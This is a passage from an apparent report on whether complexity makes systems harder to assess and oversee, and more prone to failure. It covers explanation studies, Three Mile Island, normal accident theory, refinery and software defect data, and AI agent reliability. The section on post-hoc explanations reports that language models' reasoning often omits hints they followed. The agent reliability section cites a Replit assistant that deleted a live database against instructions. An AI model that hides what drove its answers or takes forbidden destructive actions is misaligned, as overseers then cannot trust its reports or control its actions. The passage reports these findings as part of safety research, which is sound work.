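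"Too complex" here means too complex for the reviewers and time available. The team assumed that effort rises in proportion to the score, so an agency with twice the staff could accept twice the complexity without any change to the aircraft. The limit also depends on how the manufacturer presents its evidence. Sheard and colleagues think a system that reviewers could easily handle with a well-organised safety case would be too complex for them if the same evidence arrived unsorted.

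The team warned that many of its numbers were guesses, and it had not tried the formula on a full-scale aircraft. The formula also misses some of what makes a system hard to review. The team compared two designs for the stepper motor, the original and one that avoided a particularly troublesome kind of failure. The second design scored only about 6% lower, although the team judged that the original took 100% to 200% more effort to review. But when one researcher timed two readings of each safety case, the original's took about 55% longer.

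Part of the reason is that the formula treats every component as a closed box. A neural network would count as one box and add only the failures its designers had listed as able to spread beyond it. The score also depends on how finely analysts divide up the failures, because a coarse list produces fewer cases, each of which takes longer to argue. And the method starts from component failures, so it leaves out harm that arises when every component works properly. The spurious signals from the Mars Polar Lander's legs were normal behaviour, and a list of failures could easily have omitted them.

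Familiar components are also hard to score. A module that has flown safely for years scores the same as a new one with the same connections, even though reviewers have already dealt with many of its possible failures. The first question Sheard listed for further research was how large a "discount" familiar parts should get. The right size is unclear because a failure that was harmless in the old aircraft may affect something new in the next one. In a Software Engineering Institute podcast, Sheard doubted that complexity can be measured at all, because measuring it means simplifying it.

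The limit would rise if software could take over some of the reviewing. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested this on medical prediction models in which researchers had planted flaws. A language model that could only send queries to them found one kind of flaw, the underestimation of risk in a subgroup of patients, in all 24 runs. An ordinary audit script also found it in all eight affected models. But the language model reported more than a thousand other problems, and of those the researchers could check, 60% failed. Many of the failed reports described something the prediction model really did, but only at one cut-off or for one patient profile. Runs on models without planted flaws produced more reports (17.3 on average) than runs on flawed ones (10.0). Such a tool would save an assessor time in finding flaws, but some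 of that time would go to sorting through its reports.

### Complexity from the operator's side

*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) tested whether complexity makes a system harder for its operators to follow. Sammarco, an engineer at a US government mining safety laboratory, wanted to turn Perrow's theory of normal accidents into measurements engineers could make before building a system.

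The test system was a simulated controller that adjusted office lights to the daylight and to whether anyone was in the room. Thirty-two volunteers did three sets of tasks, each with a more complex and a less complex version of the controller. Each person used both versions, so they served as their own comparison, and half took the versions in one order and half in another. After each set they rated the system from 1 to 5, and Sammarco combined these ratings with notes from observers. Sammarco dropped the data from four people whose ratings were almost uniformly high and did not match what the observers saw.

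Predictability fell most, from a median rating of 4.4–5.0 for the simple version to 2.4–2.6 for the complex one. Observability, meaning how well people could tell what state the system was in, fell from 4.4–5.0 to 3.8–4.1. Usability fell least, from 4.3–4.7 to 3.8–4.0. People still found the complex version fairly usable even though they found it much less predictable, which fits the distinction between ease of use and comprehensibility.

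Sammarco also computed 15 measures of the controller's structure from a diagram of its dependencies. Five correlated with the ratings, with strengths between 0.27 and 0.54. They included the number of independent paths through the diagram and the number of links into and out of a part. The experiment supports a link between dependencies and comprehensibility, but it used one modest system and mostly technical staff. Participants also rated how predictable they thought the controller was, but were not tested on whether they could predict it.

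### Seeing inside a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could predict a model's answers, in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. For some, the model used two facts about each apartment, the floor area and the number of bathrooms; for others, it used eight. Some could see the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the model's answer. On the apartments used for the main comparisons, every version gave the same answer, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

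People who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's output, so by that test they understood it better. But they did not follow its estimates more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

People who could see the model's formula also did worse when the model was badly wrong. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it took no account of the odd combination. Everyone who had a model's help was pulled towards its price, but those who could see the formula corrected it less than those who could not. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

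The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, it also disappeared for participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably drew people's attention away from the apartment.

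The researchers themselves found the flaw easily by looking at the formula. They saw how much weight it gave to bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit that. Seeing the formula therefore helped people who examined the model in advance but hindered people who used it case by case. This means Premise 2 is better supported for designers and assessors than for operators, at least if "understanding" means knowing how the model computes its answer. Operators may benefit more from a warning that a case is unusual. However, the participants were lay people with little at stake, and the researchers caution that results could differ with specialists or other kinds of model.

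### Why a post-hoc explanation can mislead

A large neural network has no short formula that people can inspect, so developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its answer. The explanation may be a list of the most influential inputs, or a heatmap that colours the parts of an image the model seems to have relied on.

A simple explanation of a complex model has to leave something out. If it matched the model's behaviour everywhere, developers could use it in place of the model. Some methods fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case, and that formula can be wrong for other cases. Suppose a model's risk score is the square of some measurement x. Near x = 1, the straight line 2x − 1 is a good approximation. At x = 1.1, the line gives 1.20 and the model gives 1.21. At x = −1, the line gives −3 and the model gives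 1. The line also gets the direction wrong, because raising x from −1 lowers the model's score. A doctor who learned from the explanation for a patient at x = 1 that a higher x means more risk would be mistaken about a patient at x = −1.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much errors in an explanation matter to its readers. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes by whether they had a peak or a valley at a certain place. A heatmap marked that place. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the true rule and could shift the heatmap by an exact amount. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice on 20 new lines, where guessing would score 50%.

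| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

An explanation that was 70% correct was hardly better than none. Even among the 51 people given a fully correct heatmap, many performed close to chance, and only 14 could name the pattern that separated the classes. Some people predicted the AI well but described the wrong rule, so someone can predict a system without being able to explain it. Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the heatmap was fully correct. In practice, users have no way to check how correct an explanation is, and different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model.

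Language models can write out their reasoning, but this text is also an output and may omit what produced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) planted hints in questions and found that models acknowledged the hint in 51.4% of runs under ordinary instructions. An explanation need not mention a hint that the model ignored, and the researchers identified only 11 runs under ordinary instructions in which a model followed a hint but acknowledged doing so only when questioned later. Telling the models to be open raised acknowledgement to 86.4%, but it also made them more susceptible to the hints, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

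Readers are also worst at noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scene and its reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of the passages with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound passages, so these figures overstate how many errors they detected. Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the AI. Park and colleagues also examined the unedited reasoning of six models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw.

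### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026, an explanation alone did little to help people oversee an AI system. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People relied on the AI more, but their reliance on its wrong predictions grew at least as much as on its right ones. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, which matters when an operator has only three minutes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast demand for bicycles. Those who could see how the model worked made slightly smaller errors (108.75 on average, against 115.90), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

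Some people hardly look at the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its study wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail, a mistake discovered during data analysis. People who do engage with an explanation may learn something, but not enough to rely on. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants identified about a third of a model's weaknesses, compared with 17% by guessing, and being able to ask questions in conversation made no significant difference.

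AI agents give their overseers much more to read, because the agents carry out many steps before a person checks the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the usual long list of steps. The team then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate, so an official who asked them how sure they were would have been misled.

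Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which concerned reports of illegal online content, people's accuracy fell most when the AI's answer was nearly right. A better model might therefore make fewer mistakes, but those that remain might be the ones its overseers are least likely to notice.

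A few results are more encouraging. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested an AI that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. People scored on average 18% higher at finding these events with a transparent version than with an opaque one, and about 30% higher when they used the AI to check work already done. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, some people who had misread a radiology report changed to the right answer after seeing the explanation for an incorrect AI prediction, apparently because it made them think again.

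Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the design of the explanation and the task. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that heatmaps and similar methods had mixed results. Results were more consistently good when doctors were shown comparable cases, or evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Several of these studies were very small. The reviewers suggest that comparison makes doctors weigh alternatives, while a heatmap lets them look passively. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied models that first identify familiar features, such as the markings on a bird, and then use them to classify. When the model got a feature wrong, people tended to reject its final answer even if that answer was correct. Letting them correct the feature seemed to reduce the problem,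 although this analysis was exploratory.

EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An organisation that depends on human oversight can at least measure whether it works. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision, and counting how often the AI turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often it does the reverse. This record would give an assessor evidence of how well the doctor and the AI perform together. Asking doctors to decide first may also improve their decisions, as it did for the people who priced apartments before they saw the model.

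## Whether complex systems fail more often

Engineers have a simple calculation linking the number of parts to the chance of failure, but it is hard to check against real accidents. Researchers have tried with nuclear plants, oil refineries, software and, more recently, AI agents.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Engineers say a system's parts are in series if the system works only when every part works. Suppose each part has a 0.999 chance of lasting the year and the parts fail independently. The chance that the system lasts the year is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of parts. That is 0.905 for 100 parts and 0.37 for 1,000, so a system with 1,000 parts will probably fail within the year even though each part is very reliable.

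The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts, because n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The last column below uses a hypothetical 1 in 100,000 chance that each pair interacts harmfully during the year.

| Parts | Chance that some part fails | Possible pairs | Chance of a harmful interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 45 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4,950 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 499,500 | 99.3% |

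Designers can change both results. The series calculation holds only if any single failure stops the system and larger systems use parts no better than those in smaller ones. Spare parts can keep a system running after a failure, and a manufacturer who raises each part's chance of survival to 0.9999 brings the 1,000-part system's chance back to 0.905. The figures in the last column hold only if any part can affect any other. Suppose designers divide the 1,000 parts into 100 groups of ten, with a single connection between each pair of groups. That leaves 4,500 pairs of parts inside the groups and 4,950 connections between groups, and the chance of a harmful interaction drops to about 9%.

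The arithmetic is therefore a reason to expect complex systems to fail more often if everything else is equal. But other things are rarely equal, because people tend to spend more on good parts, testing and staff where a failure would be serious.

### Three Mile Island

Charles Perrow made the best-known case that complexity itself causes accidents. He had written a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The commission mostly blamed the operators. Perrow disagreed, saying "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

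In this type of reactor, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, and a tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady. Much of the following sequence comes from Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

1. A faulty valve let water into equipment that purifies the turbine's water supply, and the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Staff had noticed the fault before but had failed to fix it.
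2. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test, so the water could not get through.
3. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
4. An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed. It registered only the signal sent to the valve, and not the valve's actual position.
5. Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw the pressuriser filling up and feared that it would fill completely, which can cause serious damage, so they cut the flow to about half. In fact the core was losing water, but steam had made the readings misleading, and no instrument measured the water level in the core directly.

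More than half the core melted. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), an encyclopedia article, counts four separate failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

Perrow explained the accident by two properties of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. *Tight coupling* means there is too little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other firms' designs. But the design, by Babcock & Wilcox, also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime.

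The operators had little chance of working out what was happening in time. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. Their training covered accidents with one main cause. Perrow thought it could hardly cover combinations of failures, since failures can combine in almost unlimited ways.

Perrow called such an accident "normal" because he thought it was bound to happen eventually, however rarely, in a system with both properties. He placed whole industries on a chart according to these properties, and some of his examples are below.

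| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A failure in a dam may be impossible to stop, but engineers can understand it. Events in a university interact in complicated ways, but there is usually time to replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Only systems in the top right cell are prone to normal accidents.

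Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, but systems with complex interactions need local control because only the people closest to the machinery are likely to understand what is going wrong. An organisation can hardly do both at once. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon some of the most dangerous systems, and shrink others or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled.

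He also thought safety devices could make accidents more likely, since each device is another part that can fail or mislead. The plant's owners had added the indicator for the relief valve after an earlier failure of the same valve. Before that, operators could not easily tell whether the valve was open, but they knew they could not tell. Similarly, after the accident, experts told operators at other plants to keep the emergency water flowing, but Perrow reports that this instruction proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and experts changed it back to something closer to the old one. The publisher's summary of Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

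### Had anyone foreseen it?

Perrow's own article contains evidence against his claim that the Three Mile Island accident was unforeseeable. An engineer at another utility had described almost the same sequence of events in a memo that reached the nuclear regulator in November 1977. Two months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. The memo went from office to office for months, and the company sent it out only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

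Perrow answered that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the regulator had no reasonable way of analysing them. Even an operator who had read the right memo would have had to remember it years later and recognise that it applied.

This is a good defence of the operators, but even on this account several people had foreseen the failure, which is the objection Kroll and colleagues raise about other disasters. Premise 1 still holds in a modified form. As the number of dangerous combinations grows, the people who have to act are less likely to know about the one that occurs, even if someone else does.

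### Can the theory be tested?

Perrow defines normal accidents narrowly. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he also excludes Fukushima and reserves the term for accidents in which everyone was trying very hard to be safe. So by his account, complexity and tight coupling do not explain several of the best-known industrial disasters.

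A definition like this also makes the theory hard to refute. An accident no longer counts as normal if investigators find serious negligence, and forty years of safe operation at a complex plant don't disprove the theory, because a normal accident could still happen there. In 1984, Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl happened two years later, but it can confirm the theory only if it was a normal accident.

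Perrow did sometimes accept events as evidence against his views. Many people feared that computers would fail together when their clocks reached the year 2000. Programmers repaired many of them beforehand, and the failures that still occurred stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

Critics have also questioned how the theory defines its terms. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, complain that Perrow defined complexity and coupling mostly by example. They quote a footnote in which he admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents. If he did, the chart cannot explain those accidents. According to Sammarco's dissertation, *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related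 Embedded Computer Systems* (2003), Hopkins and Kates also objected that Perrow had no clear criteria for measuring either property.

The chart also fits accident records badly. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and that commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate, though Perrow placed both among the most accident-prone systems. Mining is relatively low on the chart but has always been dangerous. One reason for the poor fit is that the chart compares systems with different hazards, and a university, for example, cannot explode however complex it is. Another is that designs vary within an industry. Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled, but engineers usually design spacecraft conservatively, with loose coupling.

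Even so, Leveson and colleagues call Perrow's basic argument about complexity "obvious and correct". They think his mistake was applying it to whole industries instead of measuring the features of particular designs.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed this record to technical skill, constant training, attention to small problems and a willingness to let front-line workers depart from the rules in an emergency. They concluded that organisations with these habits can avoid the accidents Perrow called inevitable. Karl Weick and colleagues later included a reluctance to simplify interpretations in their list of such habits, on the view that an overly simple picture of a complex system is itself dangerous.

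The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other using accidents and near misses in the handling of US nuclear weapons, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Sammarco reports that Sagan found strong support for Perrow's theory, contrary to what Sagan had first believed. Sagan also added to the theory by finding that the organisations involved had interests of their own, which made training less effective and often kept them from learning from accidents.

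Leveson and colleagues are not persuaded that this settles the matter, because the same near misses can be evidence either that the weapons came close to disaster or that the defences worked well. They also criticise the rival school for treating the systems it studied as tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, and the researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when there are many ways to delay or divert a landing. If this criticism is right, these safety records may owe less to good habits and more to loose coupling.

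### Oil refineries

A fairer test would compare systems with the same hazards but different levels of complexity. Frederick Wolf did this with US oil refineries. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that very few researchers had tested the theory since Perrow's book appeared in 1984.

Sammarco describes how Wolf measured complexity in a sample of 36 refineries operating from 1992 to 1997. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. At each junction, staff monitor quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. The complexity index is the largest number of different states the whole refinery could be in:

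index = product, over all junctions in all processes, of the number of possible states at each junction

If staff record flow, pressure and temperature at a junction as low, normal or high, the junction has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. A process with two such junctions has 27² = 729, and a refinery with two such processes has 729² = 531,441. Many of these states could never occur in practice, so the index is useful only for ranking refineries.

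Wolf judged coupling by the type of production. Continuous processes counted as tightly coupled because their steps follow a fixed order with little slack. Batch and semi-continuous processes counted as more loosely coupled. The refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous substances.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that accidental releases also had a statistically significant link to a refinery's financial resources (p = 0.01). He suggested that managers under budget pressure may create tight coupling beyond what the process requires. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* reports the same link in a sample of 70 refineries over the same years, after allowing for complexity and coupling, and another between resources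 and staff injuries. However, capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly related to either outcome.

These results favour premise 1, but size could explain much of the pattern. Wolf's index rises with every extra process and junction, and a refinery with more of them has more places to leak. The series calculation would predict more releases from such a refinery even if its parts never interacted. A count of releases also doesn't distinguish those caused by a corroded pipe from those caused by the kind of accident Perrow described.

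Age is another possible explanation. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins on a study of US refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest. Their owners had added, linked and replaced processes over a period "that greatly exceeded the memories of those who worked in the refinery". Old equipment fails more often, so some of the apparent effect of complexity may come from wear. But controlling for age could also remove some of the real effect of complexity, because decades of additions make a refinery more complex and cause its staff to lose track of how it works.

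The 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery shows how hard it is to sort refinery accidents by cause. Before the explosion, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The level gauge measured only up to ten feet, and staff routinely ignored the alarm for higher levels, according to Understanding Society. The liquid rose past 80 feet and overflowed. As at Three Mile Island, the operators could not see the level that mattered most, but a gauge with a greater range might have helped them without any change to the rest of the refinery.

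### Software defects

Software is easier to study than refineries because a large program has thousands of files and its developers usually keep a record of every defect they fix. Researchers have long found that files that score high on complexity measures, such as the McCabe count of branches, tend to have more defects. But these files also tend to be longer, which gives them more room for mistakes.

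In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2001), Khaled El Emam and three colleagues studied a large telecommunications program whose code was divided into units called classes. As in earlier research, several measures of complexity were associated with faults that had caused failures in use. After the researchers accounted for the size of each class, none of the measures was still associated with those faults. Gil and Lalouche reached a similar result with 26 measures in *On the Correlation between Size and Metric Validity* (2017). The more closely a measure correlated with size, the better it predicted outcomes such as defects, and removing the effect of size removed most of its predictive power.

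Size and complexity are different, however. Landman and colleagues (2016) found only a moderate linear correlation between length and number of branches in 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. This report's definition of complexity includes the number of parts, and therefore size, so El Emam's result still supports leaving out unnecessary features. But it casts doubt on the separate claim that, of two programs of the same length, the one with more branches and connections will have more defects.

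The best evidence for that claim comes from research on dependencies between files. If file A uses file B, and B uses file C, a mistake in C can affect A even though A doesn't use C directly. In a badly tangled program, a large group of files all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. Daniel Sturtevant, in the MIT thesis *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013), traced these dependencies through eight versions of one company's product. He estimated that differences in this kind of complexity could account for a threefold increase in defect density, a 50% fall in programmers' productivity and a roughly tenfold increase in staff turnover. Defect density is the number of defects for a given amount of code, so longer files alone would not explain its increase.

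MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016) later studied two programs with more than 20,000 components each, and found that tightly coupled components needed more defect-related work in both. The two programs were built very differently, so the thesis's finding is less likely to be a quirk of one company. But developers did not assign files to the tangled group at random. Those files may do the hardest jobs, or people may find their defects sooner because so many other files use them. In Brooks's terms, some of their complexity may be essential. If so, untangling them would remove fewer defects than these figures suggest.

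Security flaws show a similar but less clear pattern. Shin and colleagues (2011) studied the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Their models identified more than 80% of the files with known vulnerabilities while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of the others. The models used the code's complexity, how often it had changed and who had worked on it, so these results do not show how much complexity contributed.

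*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), one of the larger recent studies of commercial software, used an automated tool sold by a company Tornhill founded to rate the quality of files in 39 companies' private codebases. Files with low ratings had 15 times as many defects as those with high ratings, and resolving a problem in them took more than twice as long on average. The tool checks for signs of complexity such as deeply nested logic, but also for very long functions, so El Emam's objection applies here as well.

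### Normal accidents and AI

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even AI systems built for narrow tasks are often opaque parts of tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, and that their errors can spread before anyone notices. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy argued in *Viewpoint* that AI systems are already highly complex and will become tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly. They considered a normal accident "only a matter of time".

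That forecast has no deadline, a weakness it shares with Perrow's. Coupling also depends on how people use a model. The same model is loosely coupled to the outside world when it drafts letters for someone to approve, and tightly coupled when it sends payments automatically to another company's model. Many AI failures so far have also been simpler than the ones Perrow had in mind. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an assistant made by the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. That failure involved a single component, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of interactions.

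Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks: general research problems and simulated customer service for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times. One of their measures is outcome consistency, which for a single task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. The measure therefore shows how predictable an agent's success is, separately from how often it succeeds.

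Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, which combined consistency with several other measures, improved only a little. It improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research problems. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving the same problem. But the newest models broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often, and their stated confidence was a better guide to their accuracy.

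Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when their tools failed or the format of their data changed, but many did worse when their instructions were reworded. This could matter a lot where agents work together, because one agent often writes another's instructions. However, the researchers tested agents only one at a time.

The series calculation suggests why chains of agents might be fragile. If ten agents each complete their step correctly 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the chain succeeds about 35% of the time. In practice, agents can sometimes correct one another's mistakes, but they can also pass them on.

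*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of agents working together in seven popular frameworks. It sorts them into flaws in system design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. Misunderstandings between agents are closest to what Perrow described, because they come from the connections between components. The other two groups look more like ordinary design faults.

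*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, in 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. These were benchmark tasks where failure could not hurt anyone, and the models were older than today's, but the results fit Perrow's view that splitting up work is riskier when the parts depend closely on one another.

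The experiment also produced a result that premise 1 would not predict. Compared with a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and the system simply combined their answers, but 4.4 times when there was a coordinator. The coordinator added dependencies, since every agent's work had to pass through it, but it could also stop mistakes before they reached the final answer.

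## When added complexity makes a system safer

Engineers often add parts, such as the coordinator in the experiment with AI agents, to contain errors and failures. Spare pumps, cross-checks and collision alarms make a system larger, but they can save lives. This is a problem for premise 3, that designers can remove much complexity without losing the function that matters, because sometimes that function is protection and the complexity provides it.

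### Enough responses for every disturbance

The most general case against simplicity comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety applies to any controller meant to hold something steady against disturbances. Suppose the weather can make a room 5° warmer or 5° cooler than its occupants want, or leave it at the temperature they want. The table shows how far the room ends up from that temperature for each possible response.

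| Weather | Heat (+5°) | Do nothing | Cool (−5°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (−5°) | 0° | −5° | −10° |
| Mild (0°) | +5° | 0° | −5° |
| Hot (+5°) | +10° | +5° | 0° |

A controller with all three responses can always reach 0°. One that has only a heater can do no better than +5° on a hot day, however good its programming. In a table like this, where no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the rule in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

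V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of responses, and K the buffering, which absorbs disturbances passively. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

If a machine must handle many different dangers, simplifying its controller beyond a certain point removes protection. Brooks would call the complexity left at that point essential.

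But the formula also shows how a designer can keep the controller simple. Thick walls increase K. If they reduce each swing from 5° to 1° and the occupants don't mind 1°, the room needs no controller. A designer can also reduce V(D), as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft far apart. And a controller can have many responses without being complex if they hardly depend on one another. The law sets only a minimum for variety, and an extra response can still do harm. MCAS gave the 737 MAX an extra response, which contributed to two crashes by correcting for a steep angle that a sensor had wrongly reported.

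### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy means having more units than the task needs, so that one can fail without stopping the system. If two independent units each work 99% of the time and either can do the job alone, the probability that both are down is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the pair works 99.99% of the time.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the units fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables both units at once, such as a flood or a mistake in a shared maintenance manual. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.001, and the chance that both units fail separately is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total chance of losing both units is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the figure for independent units.

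| Arrangement | Chance that every unit fails |
|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 |
| Two units, fully independent | 0.0001 |
| Two units, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00108 |
| Three units, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00100 |
| Two units, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.00059 |

Even with shared causes, the second unit makes total failure about nine times less likely, so redundancy is well worthwhile. A third unit adds almost no further protection. Halving the share of failures with a common cause helps much more, and designers do that by removing dependencies between the units. In this sense redundancy depends on simplicity, because extra units protect a system only to the extent that they fail independently.

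Physical separation does little to protect against software mistakes, since identical copies of a program fail on the same inputs. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently by running 27 separately written versions through a million tests each. The individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

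One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion, as quoted by the embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle, covered only "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". Versions of other programs might fail more independently.

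Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would have to run the pair for more than a million years to check that directly.

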